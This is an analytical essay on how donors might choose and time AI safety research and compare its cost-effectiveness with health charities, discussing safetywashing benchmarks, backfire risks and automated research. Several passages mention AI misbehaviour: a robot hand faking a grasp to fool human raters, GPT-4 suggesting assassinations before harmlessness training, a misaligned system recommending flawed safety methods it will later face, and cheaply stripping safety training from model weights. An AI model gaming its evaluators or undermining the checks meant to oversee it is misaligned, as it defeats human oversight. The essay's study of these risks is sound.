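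Guest and colleagues' examples of suitable work include making AI systems less inclined to seek power, detecting unusual behaviour and building misaligned models for study. Some of their reviewers disagreed with the examples, and the list dates from 2023, so it is not a reliable guide to what companies neglect now. The best choice also depends on how much money is available, because once donors have funded the projects that companies would never do, the next best project may be one that also improves products. The amount available matters more now that philanthropic funding has grown so much.

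Funders shouldn't avoid a topic just because companies spend a lot on it. Companies develop their own tests for dangerous abilities, but they benefit if the tests are easy to pass. Outside testers paid by the company have a similar problem, since a strict tester may lose the contract to a more lenient one. Delaney and colleagues therefore think governments and philanthropists should support work on such tests however much companies do themselves. Without that support, companies would still pay for tests, but perhaps not for ones their models might fail.

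Governments can sometimes make companies pay for the safety research they neglect, so donors don't have to fund all of it. Trout proposes requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through an insurer they own together. The insurer would have a reason to fund safety research, and since all the companies would contribute, none could leave the cost to its rivals. Trout expects this to help with research on control and on tests for dangerous abilities. But an insurer has little reason to fund research on entirely new kinds of AI system that its customers don't use, so that work would still depend on governments and donors.

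## What makes safety research well directed and well timed

A donor who pays for safety work that companies neglect can still waste the money or add to the danger. The research may fail to lower the risk, contrary to premise 3, or its side effects may outweigh the benefit, contrary to premise 5. How likely either outcome is depends on the project and on when its results arrive.

### How safety research can backfire

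Many safety methods make AI systems more useful, which can bring developers more revenue to spend on training more capable systems. Guest and colleagues give the example of GPT-4. Training on human feedback made it more useful, which may have made customers more willing to pay for it. Commercial success also attracts competitors. Alphabet reportedly declared a "code red" after OpenAI released ChatGPT and put much more effort into its own AI products.

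Safety research can also give ideas to capabilities researchers. One team extending the amount of text a model can handle wrote that its work depended on inspiration from research into models' inner workings. Even warnings can backfire, because the argument that AI could be very dangerous usually includes the claim that it could be very powerful. The founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI all started their companies partly because they worried about large-scale risks. Guest and colleagues think both effects may be small by now, since many people are already trying to build more capable systems and the public already hears a lot about AI's power.

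Developers may also accept more risk because they feel safer, which researchers call risk compensation. Suppose ten electricity companies use an AI system, and each has a 2% chance of a serious accident with it. The expected number of accidents is 0.2. A new safety method then halves the risk to 1%, and ten more companies adopt the system. The expected number of accidents is still 0.2, so the only benefit of the research is whatever the new customers gain from the system. If thirty companies used it, the expected number would rise to 0.3. If the method instead cut the risk by 90%, expected accidents would fall unless use grew at least tenfold.

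Research can do more harm than this if it makes a system just safe enough for its developer to release. Suppose a system would earn its developer $10 billion and be worth $50 billion to the world, including the developer. A catastrophe would cost the developer $100 billion and the world $10 trillion. The developer gains from releasing the system if the risk of catastrophe is below 10%, but the world gains only if it is below 0.5%.

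| Risk of catastrophe | Does the developer release the system? | Expected value to the world |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 0 |
| 5% | Yes | −$450 billion |
| 0.1% | Yes | +$40 billion |

Guest and colleagues call the middle row the "dangerous valley". Research that cuts the risk from 20% to 5% does great harm here, and cutting it further to 0.1% does even more good. The harm depends on the assumption that the developer would have kept the 20% system off the market. A developer that underestimated the danger, or feared losing a race, might have released it anyway, and then the first improvement would reduce the expected loss by $1.5 trillion. Partial progress would also do no harm if a regulator blocked every release with a risk above 0.5%, as it could under the licences that Guest and colleagues suggest.

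Finally, research can reassure people without protecting them. In one experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. A method may also work on present systems and fail on later ones. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been good for the world that Microsoft released its Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, without fixing its misbehaviour. Existing methods could probably have made it less blatantly misaligned but might not have worked on more capable systems, and the episode alerted many people to the problem without doing much harm.

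These are examples of possible side effects, and nobody has measured how large they are on average. Guest and colleagues expect that funders can limit them enough to make supporting alignment research highly beneficial.

### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most important test case, because safety researchers developed it and it then helped make chatbots commercially successful. Paul Christiano, who worked on the method at OpenAI, defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that it was the simplest approach with any real chance of aligning a model, and that researchers had to get it working before they could study where it fails and build something better. Debate between AI systems, for example, requires training models on people's verdicts.

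He also thought the method had done little to speed up AI, because companies could have made fairly good chatbots by training models to imitate examples of helpful answers. If safety researchers had held back, people would have underestimated the models for longer, and progress might have been more abrupt once they found out what the models could do.

His critics doubt that the method was distinctively about safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that search engines, advertisers and translation programs also learn from what users prefer. They would rather have safety researchers model lasting values such as friendship and knowledge than users' preferences about summaries or computer code. The early history of GPT-4 supports part of this criticism. OpenAI first used human feedback to make the model as helpful as possible, and only then to make it harmless. Between the two stages, a tester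 pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI down. The model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. Human feedback had made the model more willing to help with a murder and later made it more likely to refuse, depending on which answers OpenAI rewarded.

Christiano's argument about imitation is a good reason not to blame safety researchers for the whole chatbot boom, but it also limits the credit they can claim. If companies would soon have found the method or a substitute for it, the research also brought the safety benefits forward by only a short time. The remaining credit is mainly for work that built on the method, such as research on scalable oversight. That work is harder to assess because much of it is meant for systems more capable than those researchers have tested it on.

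### Safetywashing

If safety and usefulness are so hard to separate, a researcher can present ordinary progress in AI as progress in safety, sometimes without realising it. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often the field's own measures would allow this. They took a group of 26 chat models and did three things:

1. They collected the models' scores on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense.
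2. They combined these scores into a single capabilities score, using the weighted average that best separates the models from each other. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark (a standard test that gives a score), and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with each other. Ren and colleagues called anything below 0.4 low. In this selection of their results, a higher score on the benchmark always means a safer model:

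| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on scalable oversight) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
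| GCG | It resists computer-generated text designed to defeat its safeguards | −0.28 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the answer the user wants | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | It lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks mostly tracked general capability. A company could raise its scores on these by training a larger model, and then announce that its models had become safer. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one part of BBQ, a test of social bias, as a safety measure. BBQ's designers included that part only to check whether models understand the questions, and scores on it had a 0.77 correlation with capability.

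Small changes in a measure can greatly affect how closely it tracks accuracy. The Brier score, which is one test of how well a model's confidence reflects the reliability of its answers, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy because it also improves when a model gets more answers right. A measure that only compares the model's confidence with its success rate had a correlation of 0.20.

A property that correlates highly with capability may still be important, but it will probably improve as models become more capable. Ren and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve. This advice is useful, but a ranking of models can't show whether the improvement will be large enough or come soon enough. The safest of 26 models may still be dangerous. A correlation across different models also can't show whether a particular method works. Researchers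 have to test that by comparing the same model with and without the method.

Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory, which reasons from imagined catastrophes back to research problems, is a counterproductive guide for research. The correlations don't establish this, because they show only that some popular benchmarks are poor measures of what the theorists worry about, which the theorists could accept.

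### Later tests of the benchmarks

The models in that study are now old, but newer work supports much of the criticism. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and used 48 of the benchmarks in their main analysis. Models' rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to their capability than to each other, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

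In one question on BBQ, a test of bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to identify who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ was more closely related to scores on tests of reasoning than to scores on other tests of bias. Yet BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report when they release a model.

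Tests of refusal were an exception because they measured something different from capability. But models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a company could improve its refusal score just by making its model less helpful. Two benchmarks that both used a language model to grade answers were more likely to rank models alike than two that claimed to measure the same thing. Desai and colleagues add that weak agreement between safety tests doesn't prove the tests are bad, since safety may have several unrelated parts.

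Tests of AI agents have similar problems. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four of these tests with up to 22 models. In one, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and identifies the unsafe ones. The main score depends on how many unsafe records the model catches and how often it is right when it labels a record unsafe, but gives no direct credit for recognising safe records. A program that called every record unsafe would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models that produced usable answers.

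The link with capability also depended on which score Wang and colleagues used. A score that gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a general knowledge test, but the share of safe records that a model recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. They also warn about small samples. With seven models, they found an apparent trade-off between recognising safe records on R-Judge and refusing to carry out harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. Ren and colleagues used only 26 chat models, so their exact figures deserve some caution too.

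A funder therefore needs more evidence for premise 3 than a rising safety score. Useful evidence includes results on the same model before and after the change, along with its scores for general capability and for refusing harmless requests.

### Questions to ask about a project

Researchers can also look for side effects before they start. Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a sheet of 15 questions for authors to answer about their own project. The first eight are about whether the work would make advanced AI safer, and the next six compare its effects on safety and on capabilities. The last invites any other comments. Some of the questions, in simpler words, are:

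- Has anyone tested the findings on leading models or tasks? Untested ideas are plentiful in this field, and most have a low expected value.
- Would a system as able as a person already do the task about as well as is practical? If so, progress in AI may make the work redundant.
- Does the method depend on people being reliable? People make mistakes, so a safeguard that needs them not to is weak.
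- Does it make systems less capable or less profitable? If so, companies may not use it unless regulators make them.
- In people, does general intelligence or education predict the skill? If so, the project may really be about capabilities.
- How could the project speed up dangerous AI? Authors have to name at least one way.

Hendrycks and Mazeika fill in the sheet for adversarial training of image classifiers. The method makes a classifier harder to fool, but it also makes it less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train. That is good for the balance between safety and capabilities, but it is also why most companies don't use the method. The same property can therefore count in a method's favor on one question and against it on another. Companies are more likely to adopt a method if it doesn't reduce capability, and more likely still if it adds to capability, but then it may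 also hasten the danger.

Their second example is a set of text games for testing whether an agent behaves morally. To speed up their experiments, the researchers made a widely used software library generate text more efficiently, which also helps people who only want more capable models. Asking the question revealed this side effect, though hardly anyone would call it a reason to abandon the project.

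Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest that researchers try to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. The ratio is a helpful warning sign but a poor basis for choosing between projects. Suppose project A lowers risk by 10 units but raises it by 3 by speeding up AI progress, while project B lowers it by 1 and raises it by 0.1. B has the better ratio, but A does almost eight times as much good on balance. It is better to subtract the side effects from the benefit, as in the earlier formula. The sheet also relies on authors to judge their own work, which puts their grants and reputations at stake. Guest and colleagues recommend that outside experts try to find fault with the answers.

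### Scoring whole research areas

In 2020 the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored ten areas of research, from 0 to 10, on how much they would help prevent catastrophes on the scale of human extinction. He also scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective.

| Area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
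|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Theory of ideal agents | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Training several AI systems together | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Learning people's preferences | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoiding side effects of a system's actions | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Interaction between people and robots | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability (how models work inside) | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
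| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Combining many people's preferences | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Robustness and preference learning score low, though both are common in safety research. Critch is mainly concerned that a world full of AI systems could go wrong even if each one obeys its owner. He also thinks that companies will pay for robustness because they can't sell products without it. Training several AI systems together scores only 2 because its most likely use is to help companies run fleets of fast-moving machines, and machines that cooperate well could shut people out.

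He gives high scores to research that would help governments and the public make demands of AI companies. If a law requires a technique that is ten years away, companies can say that the law is impossible to obey. That excuse is much weaker if somebody has already published the technique. Such research can reduce risk even if companies don't want the results, but only if a government later makes the demand.

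Multiplying helpfulness by neglect gives a rough ranking. In 2020, accountability came first with 56 and interpretability second with 48. In the forecast for 2030, accountability still leads with 40, but interpretability drops to 16, behind the theory of ideal agents with 21. Critch expected interpretability to remain just as useful while the case for adding another researcher became much weaker.

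With four years left until the forecast date, his prediction for interpretability looks accurate. By 2025 interpretability was one of the largest areas on McAleese's list. Preference learning has also become crowded, as he expected. Better use of human feedback was the largest category in Delaney and colleagues' survey of company papers.

The theory of ideal agents has probably become more neglected, although Critch forecast a slight improvement. He thought about half of the world's progress in it came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has since stopped doing technical research. For systems that interact, the accuracy of Critch's forecast depends on how broadly we define the area. Companies have commercial reasons to train AI agents that work together, so the area as a whole may be well on the way to the score of 0 that he forecast. But hardly anyone on McAleese's list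 worked at an organisation focused on how several systems behave together, so Critch's forecast may prove wrong for the part of the area that matters most for safety.

Accountability seems to fit the forecast of moderate neglect, since funders in 2026 still wanted more specialised auditors and couldn't find enough people to start such projects. These comparisons are inexact because Critch didn't say how many researchers or dollars a score of 5 represents. The forecasts still did fairly well, but that doesn't show that his helpfulness scores are right, and those scores remain untested.

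### Protecting society instead of the system

Some research reduces the harm that AI systems can do without changing the systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a rule from engineers, who treat risk as the product of a hazard, people's exposure to it and their vulnerability. A chemical plant can reduce the hazard by using less poisonous materials, exposure by moving away from the town, and vulnerability by giving its workers protective clothing. For AI, making the system safer reduces the hazard, and fixing the software that an AI-assisted hacker would attack reduces vulnerability.

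The best argument for the second approach is that it works whichever AI system the attacker uses. Developers' safeguards protect people only from systems that still have them. Guest and colleagues cite research showing that someone with a full copy of a language model could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars on an ordinary computer.

Suppose criminals make 100 serious AI-assisted attacks on hospitals each year. Half use a commercial model and half use a model without safeguards. If new safeguards on the commercial model stop 90% of the attacks that use it, 55 attacks remain. If better hospital security stops 60% of all attacks, 40 remain. With both, 22 remain. Better security would also help against hackers who don't use AI, so its value depends less on forecasts of how capable AI will become.

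Narayanan and Kapoor's case for email filters rests on the same logic. Resilience also tends to add less to the usefulness of AI systems than alignment does, though it may still encourage risk compensation. For example, a government that trusts its defences may let companies release more dangerous models.

Resilience is weakest against the worst outcomes. Hendrycks and Mazeika write that risk also depends on people's ability to cope, which may be zero if they lose control of a very capable system. Better passwords and stocks of medicine would at most delay such a system. A funder worried mainly about fraud, cyberattacks or engineered diseases therefore has a stronger reason to choose resilience than one worried mainly about misaligned systems seizing power.

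### Early or late

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Toby Ord compared the value of working on a danger long before it arrives and shortly before. The main reason to wait is that people can't see far ahead. Suppose a dangerous type of AI system will exist in ten years. If research on it today has a 20% chance of suiting its design, and research in the eighth year has an 80% chance, a researcher-year in the eighth year is worth four times as much as one today.

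But some work is better done early. This includes setting the direction of a field, since a small change of course has more effect when there is a long way to go, and learning skills that researchers can then use for many years. It also includes growing the field. If a researcher spends this year recruiting two people who would otherwise have worked on something else, and both work on the problem in the eighth and ninth years, they contribute four researcher-years when each is most valuable.

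Early work is also necessary when each step depends on the one before. A project with five steps that take a year each can't be finished in the final year by hiring five times as many people. Ord concluded in 2014 that people should concentrate on direction, skills and growth for the next decade, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. That decade has passed, so by his reasoning more effort should now go into that research, unless highly capable systems are still far away.

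One could go further and wait until the dangerous systems exist. Guest and colleagues mention the arguments that researchers will then know what these systems look like and will have better AI tools. Waiting would also spare them from working on problems that turn out not to arise. These are good reasons to postpone work that depends on details nobody can know yet, such as a patch for one particular design. They are much weaker reasons to postpone work on the most dangerous failures, because the first system to fail this way may do its damage before anyone can study it.

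Hendrycks and Mazeika argue for building in safety early. The designers of many early internet protocols gave little attention to security, and this still causes problems. A 1984 report for the US Department of Defense on buying aircraft estimated that about 75% of the decisions critical to a system's safety come early in its development. Aircraft stay in service for decades. AI companies replace their models far more often, so they have more chances to correct a mistake, but laws, technical standards and habits of testing last longer than any one model.

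Research done early can also be ready when politicians want it. After a serious accident, politicians tend to choose from ideas that already exist, and a method that researchers have tested for years has a better chance than a new one. Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, makes a related argument for public funding. He expected that something would shock the public into paying attention to AI within one to three years. Until then, companies could make themselves indispensable to the economy and the armed forces, which would make them harder to regulate afterwards. He thought alignment research was one of the few things governments could support in the meantime, because it is fairly cheap and both parties can agree on preventing cyberattacks and engineered pandemics. The article is an opinion piece, Fox works at an AI policy think tank, and part of the one-to-three-year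 period has already passed.

### When AI systems do the research

Better tools are a reason to wait only if they can do useful safety research. Even if an AI system will be able to do in a week what takes a person a year, the value of starting now depends on how much sooner the result arrives. If people could finish a monitoring method in one year and machines would produce the same method in three, the human work adds two years of its benefits. If machines would produce it six months after people did, the human work adds only half a year of benefits, though that half year is worth more if a dangerous system appears during it.

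Human research is less valuable on problems that machines will soon solve and whose solutions are easy to check. For other problems, somebody must be able to tell a good solution from a bad one. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 safety methods, of which 10 work. A quick test passes 95% of the methods that work and 5% of those that don't. About 59 methods pass, of which 9 or 10 work. If experts need a month to examine each one properly, they will need 59 months to examine them all. If the test passed only 0.5% of the bad methods, about 14 methods would pass, and the experts would finish in 14 months.

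A better test is worth more when machines propose more methods, so automated research can raise the value of human work on evaluation. The same tools might help to design the tests, but then people would need another way to check them. For example, a system told to maximize its score on R-Judge could beat several real models by labelling everything unsafe, and a hurried reader might mistake this for progress. This could happen without any bad intention, as it did with the robot hand in front of the camera.

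A misaligned system might also have a reason to recommend methods it knows are faulty, especially if it will later be subject to them. Critics who want to halt the development of such systems consider it too dangerous to depend on advanced AI in this way. Even people who disagree have a reason to fund checks early. Researchers can test the checks now on models too weak to do much damage, by planting faults in safety work and measuring how many a reviewer finds. If they wait until AI systems produce most of the research, they will have to decide which results to trust before they know how good their judgement is.

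## Comparing AI safety research with other research

A grant for a well-designed safety project is still a mistake if the same money would do much more good in another field. To check this, we need to know how much good a dollar does in other research and outside research.

### What ordinary research returns

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimated the average return on all research and development in the United States. (This is Benjamin Jones, not Charles Jones, who wrote the model of national spending on AI risk.) They imagine that the country does no research for one year and then carries on with exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research costs but reaches every later level of productivity a year late. This gives

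benefit per dollar = (*g* ÷ *d*) ÷ *k*

where *g* is the yearly growth in income per person, *d* is the discount rate and *k* is the share of GDP that goes on research. With *g* at 1.8%, *d* at 5% and *k* at 2.7%, each dollar of research produces $13.30 of benefits.

Because the calculation covers the whole economy, it includes the cost of failed projects and doesn't count sales that one company takes from another as a benefit. But it assumes that research causes all growth in productivity and does so immediately. With a 20-year delay, the return falls to $4.90. If new ideas are useful only once companies build them into machinery, and we count that investment as a cost too, the return falls to between $4.00 and $5.30. Other corrections raise it, because official statistics miss some improvements in quality and GDP leaves out most of the value of living longer. Jones and Summers give $5 as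 a cautious estimate, say it is hard to get below $4, and think the true figure could be over $20.

These are averages. For the next dollar, Jones and Summers estimate a return of $3.70 to $11.40, depending on how much today's discoveries help later ones and how quickly extra researchers duplicate each other's work. That range is based on the uncorrected $13.30. Applying the same proportional reductions to the cautious $5 gives $1.40 to $4.30. They don't say which fields have the highest returns. GDP also doesn't measure dangers that new technology has created but that haven't yet done damage.

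### Pandemics and neglected diseases

The pandemic measures in Shulman and Thornley's package cost about $300 billion over ten years. About $176 billion is for a programme that includes vaccines and protective equipment, and $122 billion is for monitoring waste water. Shulman and Thornley estimate that reducing the yearly chance of another pandemic like Covid-19 by a fifth would be worth up to $32 billion a year, only slightly more than the measures' yearly cost. If the measures halved that chance, they would return about $2.70 per dollar.

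These figures leave out worse pandemics, and they rest on a cost estimate from October 2020, which assumed about half as many American deaths as have now occurred. On Shulman and Thornley's lowest estimate of its effect, the whole package, including the nuclear and AI measures, costs about $80,000 for each death it prevents worldwide. On their preferred estimate, it costs $16,000. Much of the money isn't for research, and the best parts of the package should prevent more deaths per dollar than the average.

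One guide to the value of research on neglected diseases is the minimum cost-effectiveness that Coefficient Giving requires of its global health grants, some of which pay for medical research. According to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), it must now expect a health grant to save at least one year of healthy life for every $100. For a child who would live another 60 healthy years, that is $6,000 per life. The minimum applies to forecasts made before the research starts, so it doesn't measure what past research achieved.

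### What a health charity can do with the money

GiveWell looks for charities that save or improve lives at the lowest cost. GiveWell (2021), in a page it last updated in November 2025, estimates what its grants from 2022 to 2024 achieved:

| Programme | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $3,500 |
| Medicine to prevent malaria | $4,000 |
| Cash for parents who have their babies vaccinated | $4,500 |
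| Malaria nets | $5,500 |

A bed net costs about $6 to deliver, but saving a life costs far more because most of the children who sleep under a net would have survived anyway. The cost of saving a life also varies within a programme. For malaria medicine, it was about $3,500 in the Nigerian state of Borno and about $6,500 in Togo.

An additional dollar does less good than these averages suggest. In GiveWell's example, saving a life with bed nets costs $5,000 where malaria is worst and $8,000 in the areas a charity would reach next.

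The benchmark is also likely to rise. GiveWell lowered its minimum standard by a quarter in 2026, so it can now fund programmes that cost a third more for the same benefit. The Slovenian newspaper Delo reports that the cost of saving one more child could rise from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more as the founders of AI companies give away their fortunes. Coefficient's Alexander Berger considers this good news because it would mean donors had already funded the cheapest ways to save lives.

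### A worked comparison

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone, and count only the 8.3 billion people now alive. AI safety research receives $1 billion a year, a little over half of what philanthropists expect to commit in 2026. Suppose also that another $1 billion would lower the risk from 1% to 0.99%.

1. Without the extra money, the expected number of deaths is 8.3 billion × 0.01 = 83 million.
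2. The money prevents 1% of them, or 830,000.
3. Each death prevented costs $1 billion ÷ 830,000, or about $1,200.

All of these inputs are assumptions, so the table also gives results for two less favourable sets. The last column counts only the roughly 340 million Americans and values each life at $10 million, as American agencies do.

| Chance of catastrophe | Share of it removed | Deaths prevented | Cost per death prevented | Benefit to Americans per $1 |
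|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 830,000 | $1,200 | $340 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 83,000 | $12,000 | $34 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 8,300 | $120,000 | $3.40 |

In the first row, safety research prevents a death for about a quarter of what a good health charity spends. In the second row, preventing a death through safety research costs two to three times what the charity spends, and in the third, more than 20 times. But safety research easily passes the government's test in all three rows. Even $120,000 per death prevented is little more than a hundredth of $10 million, and the benefits to Americans alone exceed the whole cost. If those benefits came after ten years and we discounted them at 7% a year, the $3.40 in the last row would fall to $1.70, which is still enough to pass.

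The two tests can disagree because $10 million is about 2,000 times what a health charity needs to save a life. A government comparing safety research with a new road barrier and a donor comparing it with malaria nets could therefore accept every number in the third row and reach opposite decisions. The return in the third row is also no better than that of ordinary research, which returns about $5 per dollar on average, by Jones and Summers's cautious estimate, and $1.40 to $4.30 for an additional dollar.

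We can also work backwards and ask how much of the risk the extra $1 billion must remove to equal each alternative:

| To equal | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| A health charity that saves a life for $4,500 | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| Average American research ($5 per $1, Americans only) | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| The government's test, counting Americans only | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| The government's test, at $10 million for everyone in the world | 0.00012% | 0.0012% |

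If the chance of extinction by 2100 is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, the money would have to remove about 0.7% of that risk to match the health charity. If the chance is 3%, as the AI specialists estimated, it would have to remove about 0.09%.

### Years of life

Health charities mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, calculates that if everybody died tomorrow, each person would lose 32.5 years on average. If a charity saves a child's life for $4,500 and the child lives another 60 years, each year of life saved costs $75. Safety research costs $37 per year of life in the first row of the worked comparison, so it is twice as cost-effective as the charity, rather than nearly four times as it would be if the child lived only another 32.5 years.

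The timing of the catastrophe also matters. Lewis spreads a 1% risk evenly over a century, and by the end of a century almost everyone now alive will have died of something else. If each of us had exactly 32.5 years left, a catastrophe at a random time in the next hundred years would cut our lives short by only about 5 years on average. Safety research would then cost about $230 per year of life even on the first row's assumptions, three times as much as the health charity. To favor safety research on these grounds, someone who counts only present people therefore needs to believe that much of the 1% risk falls within the next few decades.

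### Why the comparison is unfair to one side

Nobody has measured the share of AI risk that safety research removes, and no trial can compare worlds that funded this research with worlds that didn't. By contrast, GiveWell can send surveyors from house to house to check whether families still have their mosquito nets and use them. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* rates the evidence for nets as "exceptionally strong", with many high-quality studies behind it. Medical research can also produce direct evidence. Coefficient cites a large randomised trial in which giving out the antibiotic azithromycin cut child mortality by about 14%.

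Uncertainty in the estimates for AI matters even if they are as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose a funder compares ten malaria programmes with ten speculative projects, and each of the twenty would save 10 lives. The estimates for the malaria programmes lie between 9 and 11. Each speculative project's estimate is equally likely to be 1 or 19, which is right on average. At least one of the ten will almost certainly get an estimate of 19, so the funder will choose it and save 10 lives instead of the expected 19. If the speculative projects would each save only 8 lives and had estimates of 1 or 15, the funder would still choose one of them and would save two fewer lives than with a malaria programme.

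People usually overestimate the value of the option they rank first, an error decision theorists call the optimizer's curse. The error is largest where the evidence is weakest. The table in *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* is consistent with this pattern. Counting only present lives, it lists the cost of saving the equivalent of one human life as $375 for AI risk, $450 for animal welfare, $1,000 for biological risk, $1,250 for nuclear war and $4,500 for GiveWell-style health programmes. The health programmes, which have the best evidence, come last. The same order could also arise because donors have neglected the other problems, and the table alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

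Safety research can also increase the risk, whereas a malaria net is very unlikely to do as much harm as good. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the extra $1 billion raises the risk by 1% of its level instead of lowering it by 1%. The expected reduction is then only 0.2%, and the cost per death prevented rises from $1,200 to $6,000. If the chance of harm is above about 37%, the health charity is the better choice.

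### Discounting weak evidence

The natural remedy for the optimizer's curse is to discount less reliable estimates more heavily. Suppose one in ten speculative projects prevents a death for every $1,000 it spends, and the other nine achieve nothing. An assessor recognises 80% of the good projects but mistakes 20% of the useless ones for good ones. Of 100 projects, 8 good ones and 18 useless ones get a high rating, so a highly rated project has only a 31% chance of being good. Its expected cost per death prevented is about $3,250, not $1,000. If the assessor mistakes 40% of the useless projects for good ones, the cost is $5,500, the same as for malaria nets.

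Funders make cruder adjustments of this kind. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how researchers from both organisations assessed a sample of each other's grants. Coefficient's estimates were only 11% higher than GiveWell's for GiveWell's grants, but about three times as high for Coefficient's own grants, which include more policy work and research. Coefficient gave both views equal weight and now divides its own estimates by 1.6 when comparing them with GiveWell's. It adds that nobody should take such figures literally.

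These grants were in global health and similar areas, where researchers at least agree on what they are trying to measure, so a discount for AI safety should probably be larger. Dividing the benefit by three would raise the $1,200 in the first row to $3,600, about the same as the best health charities. But there is no agreed discount, and a large enough one can make any speculative project look bad. GiveWell (2017) also gives weight to the strength of the evidence and to an organisation's track record, separately from the cost estimate. This is sensible for choosing between malaria programmes, but in AI safety it would count against almost all work on disasters that have never happened, even if those disasters were likely.

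### Spreading the money

Another response is to avoid relying on one estimate. Coefficient is giving $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, about as much as it expects to commit to AI safety. Its main argument for the size of the health grant compares the good the next dollar would do through GiveWell with the good it would do through Coefficient's own health programmes. If the next dollar would do more good through GiveWell, Coefficient should move money there until it would do equal good through either.

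Diminishing returns give a large funder a reason to support several problems even if it only wants to maximise expected value. A donor with $1,000 doesn't have this reason, because such a small gift hardly changes what the next dollar achieves. If that donor trusts the estimates, the whole $1,000 should go to the best option.

Some people also want to spread money across problems in case their whole way of comparing them is wrong. Berger thinks this possibility makes it modestly more valuable to support GiveWell's safer, better-tested programmes alongside Coefficient's riskier grants. His co-author thinks the estimates already include that benefit. That position is consistent if the estimates are sound, but Berger's makes more sense if the estimates may share a mistake, for example if everyone who estimates the value of AI safety learned how from the same few people.

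Beliefs about AI also affect the health budget. Coefficient expects that AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that poor countries would need less aid later, which is a reason to spend health money sooner.

### Paying for information first

A funder who can't tell which row of the worked comparison is right could pay to find out. Suppose it has $1 billion and thinks the first and third rows are equally likely. Safety research would then prevent either 830,000 deaths or 8,300, which is about 419,000 in expectation, or $2,400 each. A health charity that could absorb the money at $4,500 per life would save about 222,000. Safety research is the better choice on average, although there is an even chance that the charity would have saved 27 times as many people. (Averaging the costs per death, $1,200 and $120,000, would wrongly suggest a price of about $60,000.)

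If a study could show for certain which row was right, the funder would choose safety research in the first case and the health charity in the third. The expected number of lives saved would rise to about 526,000, so the study would be worth up to $200 million.

A study that could be wrong is worth far less. If it were wrong a quarter of the time, safety research would still prevent about 214,000 deaths in expectation after a discouraging result, almost as many as the charity would. The funder would therefore gain very little by switching to the charity. Since information is valuable only to the extent that it might improve a decision, the study would be worth only about $10 million.

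This is a reason to be selective about research on the effects of safety research. A study of whether a monitoring method catches planted faults can lead a funder to drop the method, but another survey of experts' estimates of extinction risk would probably change few grants. GiveWell also pays for information. According to its *Metrics Report 2025*, 5% of the $427 million it directed that year went to research, scoping and planning grants. GiveWell doesn't estimate the cost-effectiveness of its monitoring surveys, because they save nobody directly and only improve later decisions.

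Safety funders could learn some of the same things by starting with small grants and writing down in advance what result would persuade them to stop. They would learn whether a method works on today's models, but not how much it reduces the risk of a catastrophe.

### One person's choice

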